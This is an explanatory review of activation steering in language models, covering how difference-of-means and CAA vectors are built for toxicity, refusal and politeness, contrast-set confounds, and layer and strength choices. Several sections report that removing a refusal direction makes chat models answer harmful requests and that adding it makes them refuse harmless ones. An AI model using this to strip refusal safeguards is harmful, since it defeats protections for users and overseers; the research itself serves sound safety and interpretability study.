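# Steering toxicity, refusal and politeness in language models with activation directions

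## What an activation direction is and how it changes a model's output

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and to make each prediction it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Steering adds another list of numbers to those activations partway through the computation. A well-chosen list makes the model write more politely, for example, or less abusively. Researchers usually find the list to add by comparing the activations that two groups of example texts produce, such as toxic comments and harmless ones.

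### From tokens to activations

Most language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) breaks their computation into five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each an ID number; "cat" might become 1777. The model looks up each number in a table to get a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer in turn transforms this vector. The model uses the final vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

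Steering happens while the layers are at work. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how "bank" can end up with different numbers after "river" than after "savings". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) then processes each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Leaving out some details, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions, where *x* is the token's vector as it enters:

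*x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)*

*x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)*

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the running total of a token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added to it. The stream is itself a vector, with hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the state of this stream for one token at one layer, so a 30-token prompt in a 40-layer model gives 1,200 activations.

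This additive design makes steering easy. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 is therefore available to later layers just as if layer 15 had produced it, and attention can carry its influence to later tokens. Its effect on the output is much harder to predict because, as Braun notes, many non-linear operations lie between a middle layer and the next word. Researchers can't determine the effect from the vector alone, so they have to add it and examine the text the model generates.

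### Directions, and the hypothesis behind them

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space sets how much each number changes relative to the others as the point moves.

In an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose toxic texts give an average activation of (3, 1) and non-toxic texts an average of (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference of means, (2, 0), which points along the first axis. A new activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is the part that lies along this direction. The remaining 4 lies at right angles to it. In a real model, the direction would normally run across thousands of axes, and there is no reason to expect any single axis to stand for toxicity. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual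 stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions like this one. An early form of it came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step separated male from female. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis by giving each concept its own vector and treating an activation as the sum of the vectors of all the concepts it encodes. If that were exactly right, steering would be easy to justify, because adding more of the politeness vector would strengthen politeness in the activation and change nothing else.

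The linear representation hypothesis is not exactly right. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral. It is hard to see what would refute the weak version, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is a feature it doesn't cover. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

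Lee and colleagues propose asking whether a feature is represented linearly only with respect to a particular model, a particular place in it and one dataset. Their survey illustrates why with a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction separating two groups. Probes for "black stone" against "white stone" were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but researchers had first tried describing the stones in a different way. The choice of dataset can matter just as much. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one.

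Steering needs only a usable direction for the one behaviour at issue in the model at hand, so it does not depend on the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The requirements on that direction are still demanding, and Braun lists most of them. The direction should be the same across contexts, or a vector computed from one set of texts will fail on another. Moving further along it should strengthen the behaviour smoothly. It should also lie at right angles to the directions of other concepts, since otherwise changing one changes the rest. A notorious failure on this last point comes from word vectors, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse".

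Lee and colleagues point out that a probe can show that a concept is readable from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information when it writes. Testing that requires an intervention, such as steering. The main mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to a model's last layer. Experiments, however, tend to find the clearest directions and the strongest steering effects in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

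Braun concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false of transformers, but that a linear approximation works for some concepts over a useful range. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it means steering may not work for a given behaviour and has to be tested on each one.

### The steering equation

The basic operation fits on one line:

*h′ = h + a·v*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* the steering vector, *a* the steering strength and *h′* the activation that the model carries forward. The model is pushed toward the behaviour when *a* is positive and away from it when *a* is negative. In the invented two-number model, steering the activation (2.5, 4) with *v* = (2, 0) and *a* = −1 gives (0.5, 4), which reduces the toxic component and leaves the other number unchanged. Most of the practical difficulty is in computing *v* and choosing where to add it and how large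 to make *a*.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) shows that a family of published methods uses this same equation when the model runs. The paper calls this family constant activation steering, because *a* and *v* are the same at every token where the method intervenes.

A prompt such as "be polite" also changes the activations of every token that follows, but the model computes the change itself. Heyman and Vandeputte measured that change by running the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, a prompt for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) shifted some tokens strongly and left others almost unchanged. Constant steering shifts every token by the same amount, which may be part of the reason it often does worse than a good prompt. However, its strength is easier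 to adjust, since one can increase *a* by a tenth but there is no obvious way to make an instruction a tenth stronger.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, changes the weights themselves. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with steering. A linear step inside a layer computes *W·h + b*, where *W* is a grid of weights and *b*, the bias, is a list of numbers that the step adds whatever the input. Fine-tuning can alter both, while steering is equivalent to altering only *b*. For a step with 4,096 numbers going in and 4,096 coming out, steering therefore has 4,096 adjustable values, compared with about 16.8 million for fine-tuning. A steering vector also adds the same numbers whatever the text is about, whereas the effect of a change to *W* can depend on the text. In the paper's experiments, increasing the strength of either intervention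 made the target concept more likely and the text less coherent.

### How the method developed

The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022). They wanted to know whether a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed, already held what it needed to produce any given sentence. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it in many small steps, using gradient descent, until adding it to GPT-2's activations made the model write that sentence. This worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle layers, and badly at the very start or end of the network.

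A vector that yields only one sentence has limited use, but the same paper also describes an early form of the later method. Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant and business reviews and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. Adding the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed nothing at a strength of 1.0, but at 1.5 the model wrote "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative gave rougher results, and high strengths made the model repeat itself.

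In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors without the gradient descent used in earlier work. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first to get the steering vector. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

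Subtracting the activations for one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", keeps every difference between them, not just sentiment. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues criticised activation addition for working on some behaviours and prompts but not on others. (The paper is often cited under Panickssery's earlier name, Rimsky.) Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.

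"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested the method on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, a model already trained to be helpful and safe. The paper made the method popular, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the behaviour. One behaviour was corrigibility, here a willingness to let people modify the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. For sycophancy, adding a vector meant to raise it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

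Arditi and colleagues then applied the difference of means to refusal, in which a chat model declines to do what a user asks. They averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting vector made 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. These results helped persuade researchers that a direction can control a behaviour people care about.

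### Toxicity, refusal and politeness

Toxicity, refusal and politeness are different kinds of property, but they are easy to confuse because a well-behaved assistant tends to be civil, harmless and willing to refuse.

Toxicity is a property of a text's content. The usual working definition comes from Perspective API, a free service that scores comments automatically. Perspective API's *How it Works* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive other people out of the conversation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), the best-known toxicity test for language models, treats the service's score as a probability and sets the threshold for toxicity at 0.5. Much of the steering literature took its definition from that paper. The definition will remain in use after the service closes on December 31, 2026, the date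 given in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

A text counts as a refusal only in relation to a request, and danger is one of several reasons to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) distinguishes 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are beyond the model's abilities or too vague to act on, and finds that their directions differ. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusal, and a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. This makes Arditi's vector harder to interpret, because it came from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers to the same request.

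Politeness is a way of speaking that shows regard for the listener through greetings, softened phrasing and forms of address, whatever the message is.

Suppose a user asks for an insulting limerick about a neighbour. "I'd rather not, but I'd be glad to help with a friendly one" is a polite refusal. "No" is a curt refusal, but hardly toxic. "Certainly, with pleasure", followed by the limerick, is polite and compliant, but its content is toxic.

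In practice, these behaviors overlap. The definition of toxicity begins with the word "rude", so a vector that only makes a model more polite could also lower its toxicity score. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too much on swearwords and slurs, and that they overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". A detector may therefore miss a contemptuous paragraph written politely, yet flag a friendly one that contains a swearword.

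## Choosing the contrasting examples

A steering vector made by subtracting one group's average activations from another's captures every systematic difference between the two groups of examples, intended or not. If the toxic texts are about football and the non-toxic ones about cooking, the vector will push the model toward football as well as toward abuse. The two groups together form a contrast set, and most of the skill in building one is in making the groups alike in everything except the behaviour.

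### A contrast set for each behaviour

For toxicity, the examples can come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset from Gehman and colleagues that gives each sentence a Perspective API score. Sentences above the 0.5 threshold can form the toxic group, and low-scoring sentences the other. Because the API is biased toward rating swearwords as toxic, the toxic group may consist largely of sentences that contain them.

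For refusal, researchers usually contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) took 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used 100 of each and kept a harmful request only if the model under study refused it.

Contrasting examples for politeness need to give the same information in different tones, and a language model can write these in bulk. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 72 pairs of responses for each of 500 other concepts. Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept.

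These invented pairs are mild examples of the three contrasts:

| Behaviour | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | "You'd have to be an idiot to enjoy this film." | "You'd have to be patient to enjoy this film." |
| Refusal | "How can I copy an essay without getting caught?" | "How can I cite an essay without making mistakes?" |
| Politeness | "It closes at six. I hope you enjoy your visit this evening." | "It closes at six. Try reading the sign on the door yourself." |

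Real datasets rarely consist of matched pairs. An abusive sentence from the web doesn't come with a harmless version, so someone has to write one or do without it.

### What each format holds fixed

| Format | Holds fixed | Lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Two unpaired groups of texts or requests | Very little, unless someone balances the groups | Topic, wording, length and source, as well as the behaviour |
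| One group against average text | Only what the group shares with ordinary text | Everything distinctive about the group |
| Multiple-choice answer letters (CAA) | The whole prompt except its last letter | The letter, and the behaviour it stands for |
| Full responses to the same request | The request | The wording and length of the answer, as well as the behaviour |
| Opposite instructions before the same request | The request | The instruction, and everything else it implies |

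Unpaired groups are the easiest to collect. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, average activations over a set of benign prompts and a set of toxic ones, and the two sets can differ in size. Pairing the examples would give the same vector, however they were matched, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing helps because it makes both groups cover the same topics in the same proportions. As Braun points out, it also lets one check how closely each pair's difference lines up with the final vector. The result of that check does depend on how the examples are matched.

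Some behaviours, such as writing a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations for a set of target texts and subtracted the average for a sample of general training text. This removes an offset that all of a model's activations share. Without the subtraction, the words most closely associated with their fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors were identical, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After it, the fantasy vector's top words were "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

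The answer-letter format of CAA keeps the most constant between the two prompts in a pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2, after choosing a letter, went on to argue for that option, which suggests that a single letter can represent a behaviour. Their refusal set includes a question about how to plagiarize an essay without detection, with one option that helps and one that declines. Both prompts contain the same improper question, so they differ only in whether the model helps or declines.

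The drawback of using answer letters is that the activations for "A" and "B" always differ, so if the refusing option were always A, the vector would partly encode the letter A. Panickssery and colleagues therefore plotted the activations in two dimensions and checked whether they separated by behaviour as well as by letter. The separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal it emerged suddenly at layer 10 of the 7-billion-parameter model. A set of examples whose activations separate only by letter probably won't give a useful vector.

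Full responses are the natural choice for politeness because they are closer to what the model will write in use. They are a less controlled comparison, though, because two answers that differ in tone will also differ in many of their words.

Opposite instructions are the quickest contrasting examples to write but also the easiest to get wrong. To compare CAA with ordinary prompting, Panickssery and colleagues wrote two system prompts (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message) for sycophancy, "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good" and "You think for yourself and are always truthful". These are fine as prompts, but if they were used as a contrast set, the first would mix flattery with kindness and the second would mix honesty with independence.

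None of these formats is clearly best. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well on average.

### Differences that do not average out

Jorgensen and colleagues write the activation for example *i* as a sum of three parts:

*xᵢ = αᵢ·f + b + vᵢ*

Here *f* is the direction of the behaviour, *αᵢ* is how strongly the example shows it, *b* is the offset common to all activations and *vᵢ* is everything else about that particular text. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes *b*, but the *vᵢ* cancel over many examples only if they are unrelated to the grouping. If all the toxic texts are about football and the non-toxic ones are not, the football part of *vᵢ* remains in the result. A difference like this, which accompanies the behaviour but isn't part of it,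 is called a confound. Collecting more examples of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual accidental differences as length, syntax, shared words, answer format and how the prompt frames the task. For politeness, the obvious risk is length, because greetings and softened phrasing add words. Polite answers written without a length limit will tend to be longer, and the resulting vector may partly steer the model towards longer answers. The two politeness examples above each have 12 words to avoid this.

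When the harmful and harmless requests in a refusal set come from different collections, the vector also captures any phrasing peculiar to one collection. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open Olmo models, warns that such directions can rely on surface wording or sentence structure. They may then separate held-out examples from the same collections very well but fail on requests from elsewhere. The best remedy is to match topics, for instance by pairing a request about hiding plagiarism with one about citing sources, and to test the vector on a collection that supplied none of the examples.

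The chat template, which wraps each message in fixed markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends, can also affect the vector. If only one group has the markers, or if the groups have different system prompts, the vector will contain that difference too. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* put all 900 requests in the same single-turn format, with the same system prompt. It makes sense to use the format that the model will see during steering.

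Even with balanced groups, the choice of opposite affects what the vector does. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments, using either a vector based on non-toxic comments or one based on "loving" text written by GPT-3.5. The loving vector reduced toxicity most but also made the continuations much more positive, while the non-toxic vector reduced toxicity with little change in sentiment. Neutral text is therefore a better opposite when the goal is to make a model less abusive without making it much more positive.

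### Separating harmfulness from refusal

The best-studied confound is between harmfulness and refusal, which go together in the standard refusal set. Filtering makes this worse. Arditi and colleagues removed from their validation and test sets any harmful request that the model seemed likely to answer and any harmless one that it seemed likely to refuse. This ensures that the examples show the intended behaviour, but it removes the cases that could distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

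In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmful but answered, and harmless but refused. They recorded activations at two places in each prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. At each place, they used the first two groups as reference clusters and measured which cluster the requests in the other two were closer to.

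At the end of the instruction, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the template, requests clustered by whether the model would refuse them, so a harmless request it would refuse was near the refused harmful ones. Each position yields a different direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

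Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the unsteered model answered "No". With the harmfulness direction added, it answered "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. With the refusal direction added, it generally still answered "No".

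One problem is that "No" is itself a word of refusal. In the discussion of a forum post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at a fairly shallow level, by making words of refusal more likely, and that the model's answers would be mixed without the forced choice. The evidence that the first direction represents harmfulness is therefore good, but it is less clear what the second represents.

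The separation has practical value. On the Qwen2 model, a detector based on the harmfulness clusters recognized 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which was built to detect harmful content. *HARC* (2026) has since built a training method on the same distinction.

The position at which one reads the activations matters as well as the choice of examples. A vector computed from harmful and harmless requests at the end of the template should mostly reflect refusal, even though the two groups also differ in harmfulness. If the activations are read at the end of the instruction instead, the vector should mostly reflect harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, so a set meant to capture harmfulness has to include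 every category of interest. The cleanest way to isolate refusal is to use the same request in both groups, as CAA does.

### How many examples are enough

Random differences between examples do shrink as a set grows, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) works out how fast. If one group is fixed and the other is a random sample of *N* examples, the total variance of the difference of means is

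*variance = (spread of single activations) / N*

The typical error in a group's mean activation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Going from 32 to 128 examples halves the error, and halving it again takes 512. When both groups are samples, the variances of their means add, so the smaller group limits the precision, and even a thousand non-toxic sentences can't make up for having only 20 toxic ones.

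Researchers often use one or two hundred examples per group. The refusal sets mentioned so far have 100, 128 and 450 requests per group, and the CAA set has 408 pairs. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for other behaviours. *TARDIS* (2025) found that 100 to 200 samples were enough for a quite different task, adapting a model to text from another period.

More capable models seem to need fewer contrasting examples. *What's the plan?* (2026) steered the rhymes of Gemma 3 models with vectors built from up to 85 examples per rhyme family. Extra examples mostly helped the weaker models, and the most capable ones could be steered with a few pairs or even one.

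Very small sets are also risky because the result depends on which examples they contain. Yang and colleagues drew five different subsets of 24 labelled responses for each concept, computed a difference of means from each and scored the steered text from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance and fluency. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, steering improved the score by 0.03 on average, which was less than the standard deviation of 0.04 between subsets. In the 9-billion-parameter version the average gain was 0.21, so 24 responses were enough to produce a real effect there. As a control, they also computed vectors after assigning the responses to the two groups at random, and the gain was close to zero in both models.

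### Building contrasts automatically

Writing hundreds of matched pairs by hand is slow. AutoLexSteer, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, automates this, originally for steering a model from one word to another. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it builds pairs of prompts that ask the model to guess a word from clues. Both prompts include "money" and "finance", but the prompt for "bank" adds "teller" and "account", while the prompt for "treasury" adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep the topic fixed, so the difference in activations should come from what separates a bank from a treasury.

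OpenAI's GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters then discard most of them:

1. A set of fixed rules drops a pair if any clue gives the answer away or is too vague to be useful, such as "thing", or if the lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. A second call to GPT-4o checks that the clues fit their words and that the two lists are balanced.
3. A simple classifier tries to tell the two lists apart from the model's own activations, and the pair goes if it can't do so reliably.
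4. A last step merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 remain, so using a language model's contrast pairs without checking them is risky.

The word experiments also showed that using several contrasting words helps. A vector built only from "treasury" and "bank" worked on sentences that would have ended in "treasury", but often failed on those that would have ended in "lender". Averaging the vectors for five source words raised the mean score for reaching the target from 0.66 to 0.79 out of 2. The combined vector also scored 0.59 on related words that Wang and colleagues had held out.

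They then tried the same approach on behaviours. For refusal, they contrasted the word "refusal" with "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and averaged the three vectors. They tested the result in Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and 100 harmless prompts, which it should not. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 2 (clear refusal):

| Method | Harmful requests (higher is better) | Harmless prompts (lower is better) |
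|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| CAA | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| AutoLexSteer | 1.66 | 0.28 |

AutoLexSteer made the model refuse more often than CAA did where refusal was appropriate, and it caused about half as much over-refusal, though still over three times as much as in the unsteered model. This is surprising because its contrast set consists of word puzzles and contains no requests. However, the two methods also differ in format and source material, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the filtering.

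The process is also less automatic for behaviours than for words. It still generates the pairs, but a person has to decide what the opposite of the behaviour is. Wang and colleagues chose the three opposites of "refusal" by hand, and they had to switch off the check for near-synonyms because it was deleting good clues, such as "truthful" for "honest". They call the behavioural results preliminary.

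### Checking a contrast set

- Read a random sample from each group and write down every difference other than the behaviour.
- Compare the groups on length, topic and source. If length alone predicts which group an example belongs to, rebalance them.
- Run the model on every request in a refusal set to see which ones it actually refuses. Keep the exceptions, since they help to separate refusal from harmfulness.
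- Give both groups the same chat template and system prompt, and use the same ones when steering.
- In a multiple-choice set, put the target behaviour under A half the time.
- Compute the vector separately from two random halves of the set. If the two vectors point in clearly different directions, collect more examples.
- Shuffle the group labels and compute the vector again. It should have almost no effect on the behaviour.
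- Keep the test examples out of the contrast set, and take at least some of them from a different source.

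## Computing the direction and choosing layer, position and strength

Once the contrast set is ready, computing a steering vector takes a few lines of code and one forward pass per example. It takes much longer to decide where to read the activations, where to add the vector and how strongly to add it, and a poor choice can make a good vector look useless.

### The procedure

1. Set aside part of the contrast set for choosing settings and another part for a final test. Run the model on the remaining examples and record one activation *h* for each, at every layer under consideration.
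2. At each layer, average the activations of the examples that show the behaviour, and separately of those that don't: *μ⁺ = (1/n⁺) Σ hᵢ⁺* and *μ⁻ = (1/n⁻) Σ hᵢ⁻*, where *n⁺* and *n⁻* are the sizes of the two groups.
3. Subtract the second average from the first: *v = μ⁺ − μ⁻*.
4. If wanted, normalise the vector by dividing it by its own length: *v̂ = v / ‖v‖*. The length ‖*v*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *v*.
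5. Try several layers and strengths on the first held-out part, and keep the setting that changes the behaviour most without spoiling the text.
6. While the model generates, add the vector at the chosen layer: *h′ = h + a·v*.

Whether to normalise the vector in step 4 is a matter of convenience. Without normalisation, a strength of 1 moves an activation by exactly the distance between the two averages, so 1 is a sensible first guess. With normalisation, 1 no longer has that meaning, but vectors from different methods have the same length, so their strengths can be compared.

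### A worked example

In a hypothetical model whose activations have two numbers, two toxic texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two non-toxic texts give (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average (1, 2). The difference of means is (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because the second activation number varies within both groups but has the same average in each.

There are three common ways to use this vector to make a new activation less toxic. One can subtract it, remove the activation's projection along it, or reset that projection to its average in the non-toxic group. With *v̂* = (1, 0), they give these results for a toxic activation, (4, 1), and for one that is already at the non-toxic level, (1, 1):

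| Operation | Formula | (4, 1) becomes | (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the vector | *h − v* | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Remove the projection | *h − (h·v̂)v̂* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reset the projection | *h − (h·v̂)v̂ + (μ⁻·v̂)v̂* | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Subtracting and resetting give the same result for (4, 1) only because 4 is the toxic average. For (1, 1), subtraction overshoots to −2, well below any non-toxic example, because it moves every activation by the same amount regardless of where it starts.

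Overshooting also seems to happen in real models. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) added a refusal vector to a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer over the whole test set, but lowered it by about 34 percentage points on multiple-choice questions where the model already favoured that answer.

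Removing the projection has a different weakness, which is that it treats zero as neutral. The non-toxic texts in the example average 1 along the toxic direction, so an activation at 0 is already unusual. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that real activations often sit far from zero and that the normal level of a behaviour is rarely "none". They use the third operation with an added term:

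*h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂ + (μ⁻·v̂)v̂ + a·v*

This operation is called affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. Whatever the projection was before, *a* = 0 sets it to the average for the group without the behaviour, and *a* = 1 sets it to the average for the group with the behaviour. In the example, *a* = 1 would move both (4, 1) and (1, 1) to (4, 1).

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine version on refusal in ten models, where a given strength produced more consistent behaviour across prompts than it did with plain addition. In a recurrent model (not a transformer), removing the projection turned the output into gibberish, while the affine version left it readable. However, the affine version sets the projection to the same value for every prompt, which discards the model's estimate of how much of the behaviour suits each one. Plain addition keeps those differences, so it is better for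 making a model more polite while still letting it adapt to the situation.

Now suppose the toxic texts are also longer, and that the second number tracks text length. Their activations become (3, 3) and (5, 5), with an average of (4, 4), and the difference of means becomes (3, 2). Its cosine similarity with the intended direction is its first number divided by its norm, 3/√13, or 0.83. Despite this high similarity, subtracting the vector from (4, 1) gives (1, −1), which removes two units of text length along with three units of toxicity.

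If the direction *u* of the confound is known, replacing *v* with *v − (v·u)u* removes it. With *u* = (0, 1), this turns (3, 2) back into (3, 0). In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in a language model. They deliberately skewed the data for ten concepts so that about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 out of 2. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.58.

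Usually nobody knows the confound in advance. Xenos and colleagues therefore compare the target concept with many others, and keep only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target's activations vary more than the others'. This recovered a score of 0.54 without topic labels. The method still requires labelled examples of several other concepts, and it could fail to remove a confound that affects only the target group.

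### Other ways to compute the direction

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. It doesn't use the labels, so it finds the behaviour's direction only if the behaviour is the largest source of variation. On the four original activations, before the change in length, the first principal component is about (0.93, 0.36), because variation in the second number tilts it away from the behaviour's direction. On the two toxic activations alone, it is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes.

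A third version applies PCA to the differences between paired examples. In the worked example both differences are (3, 0), so no variation remains after PCA subtracts their average, and the first component is undefined. Im and Li note that this always happens in the ideal case, where adding one vector turns every negative example into its positive partner.

PCA also does not determine the sign of the vector, since *v* and −*v* describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects both groups onto the component and reverses the component if the group with the behaviour has the lower average projection. Without a check like this, a vector meant to reduce toxicity could increase it.

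A linear probe is trained on the labels to tell the groups apart. Braun points out that its direction can separate them better than the line through their averages. In the example, the widest separation is along (0.71, −0.71), where the gap between the groups is 2.1, compared with 1 along the first axis. But moving the toxic average (4, 2) back across that gap takes it to (2.5, 3.5), which is still far from the non-toxic average of (1, 2). A direction that detects toxicity very well can therefore be mediocre for removing it.

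The example exaggerates the problem because both groups are spread out along the same diagonal. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method related to the probe, finds the direction with the most variation between groups relative to the variation within them. If the variation within groups is equal in all directions, this direction is exactly the difference of means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) derives conditions under which the two directions are closely aligned.

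Im and Li also give a mathematical argument for the difference of means. Of all possible vectors, it minimises the average of

*‖h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)‖²*

which is the squared distance between each positive activation and its steered negative partner. The proof is short, since an average is always the point with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of points. But the theorem is about activations, and text that a model generates from a nearby activation needn't be similar, so the methods still have to be compared by experiment.

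Im and Li compared four of these methods on seven behaviours in multiple-choice questions, always at the same layer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on free text, using 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines the presence of the concept with the relevance and fluency of the text.

| Method | Probability of the refusing answer, seven-behaviour study | Average steering score, 500 concepts |
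|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| PCA on paired differences | 0.64 | not tested |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | not tested | 0.13 |
| PCA on activations | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Vector learned by gradient descent | not tested | 0.03 |
| Vector learned for detection and steering together | not tested | 0.54 |

Poor detection doesn't explain the probe's low score. Wu and colleagues found that the probe and the difference of means each ranked a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. Im and Li found that their probe pointed in nearly the right direction but was much too short. Length can't explain the result on the 500 concepts, though, because both directions there had unit length and each had its own tuned strength.

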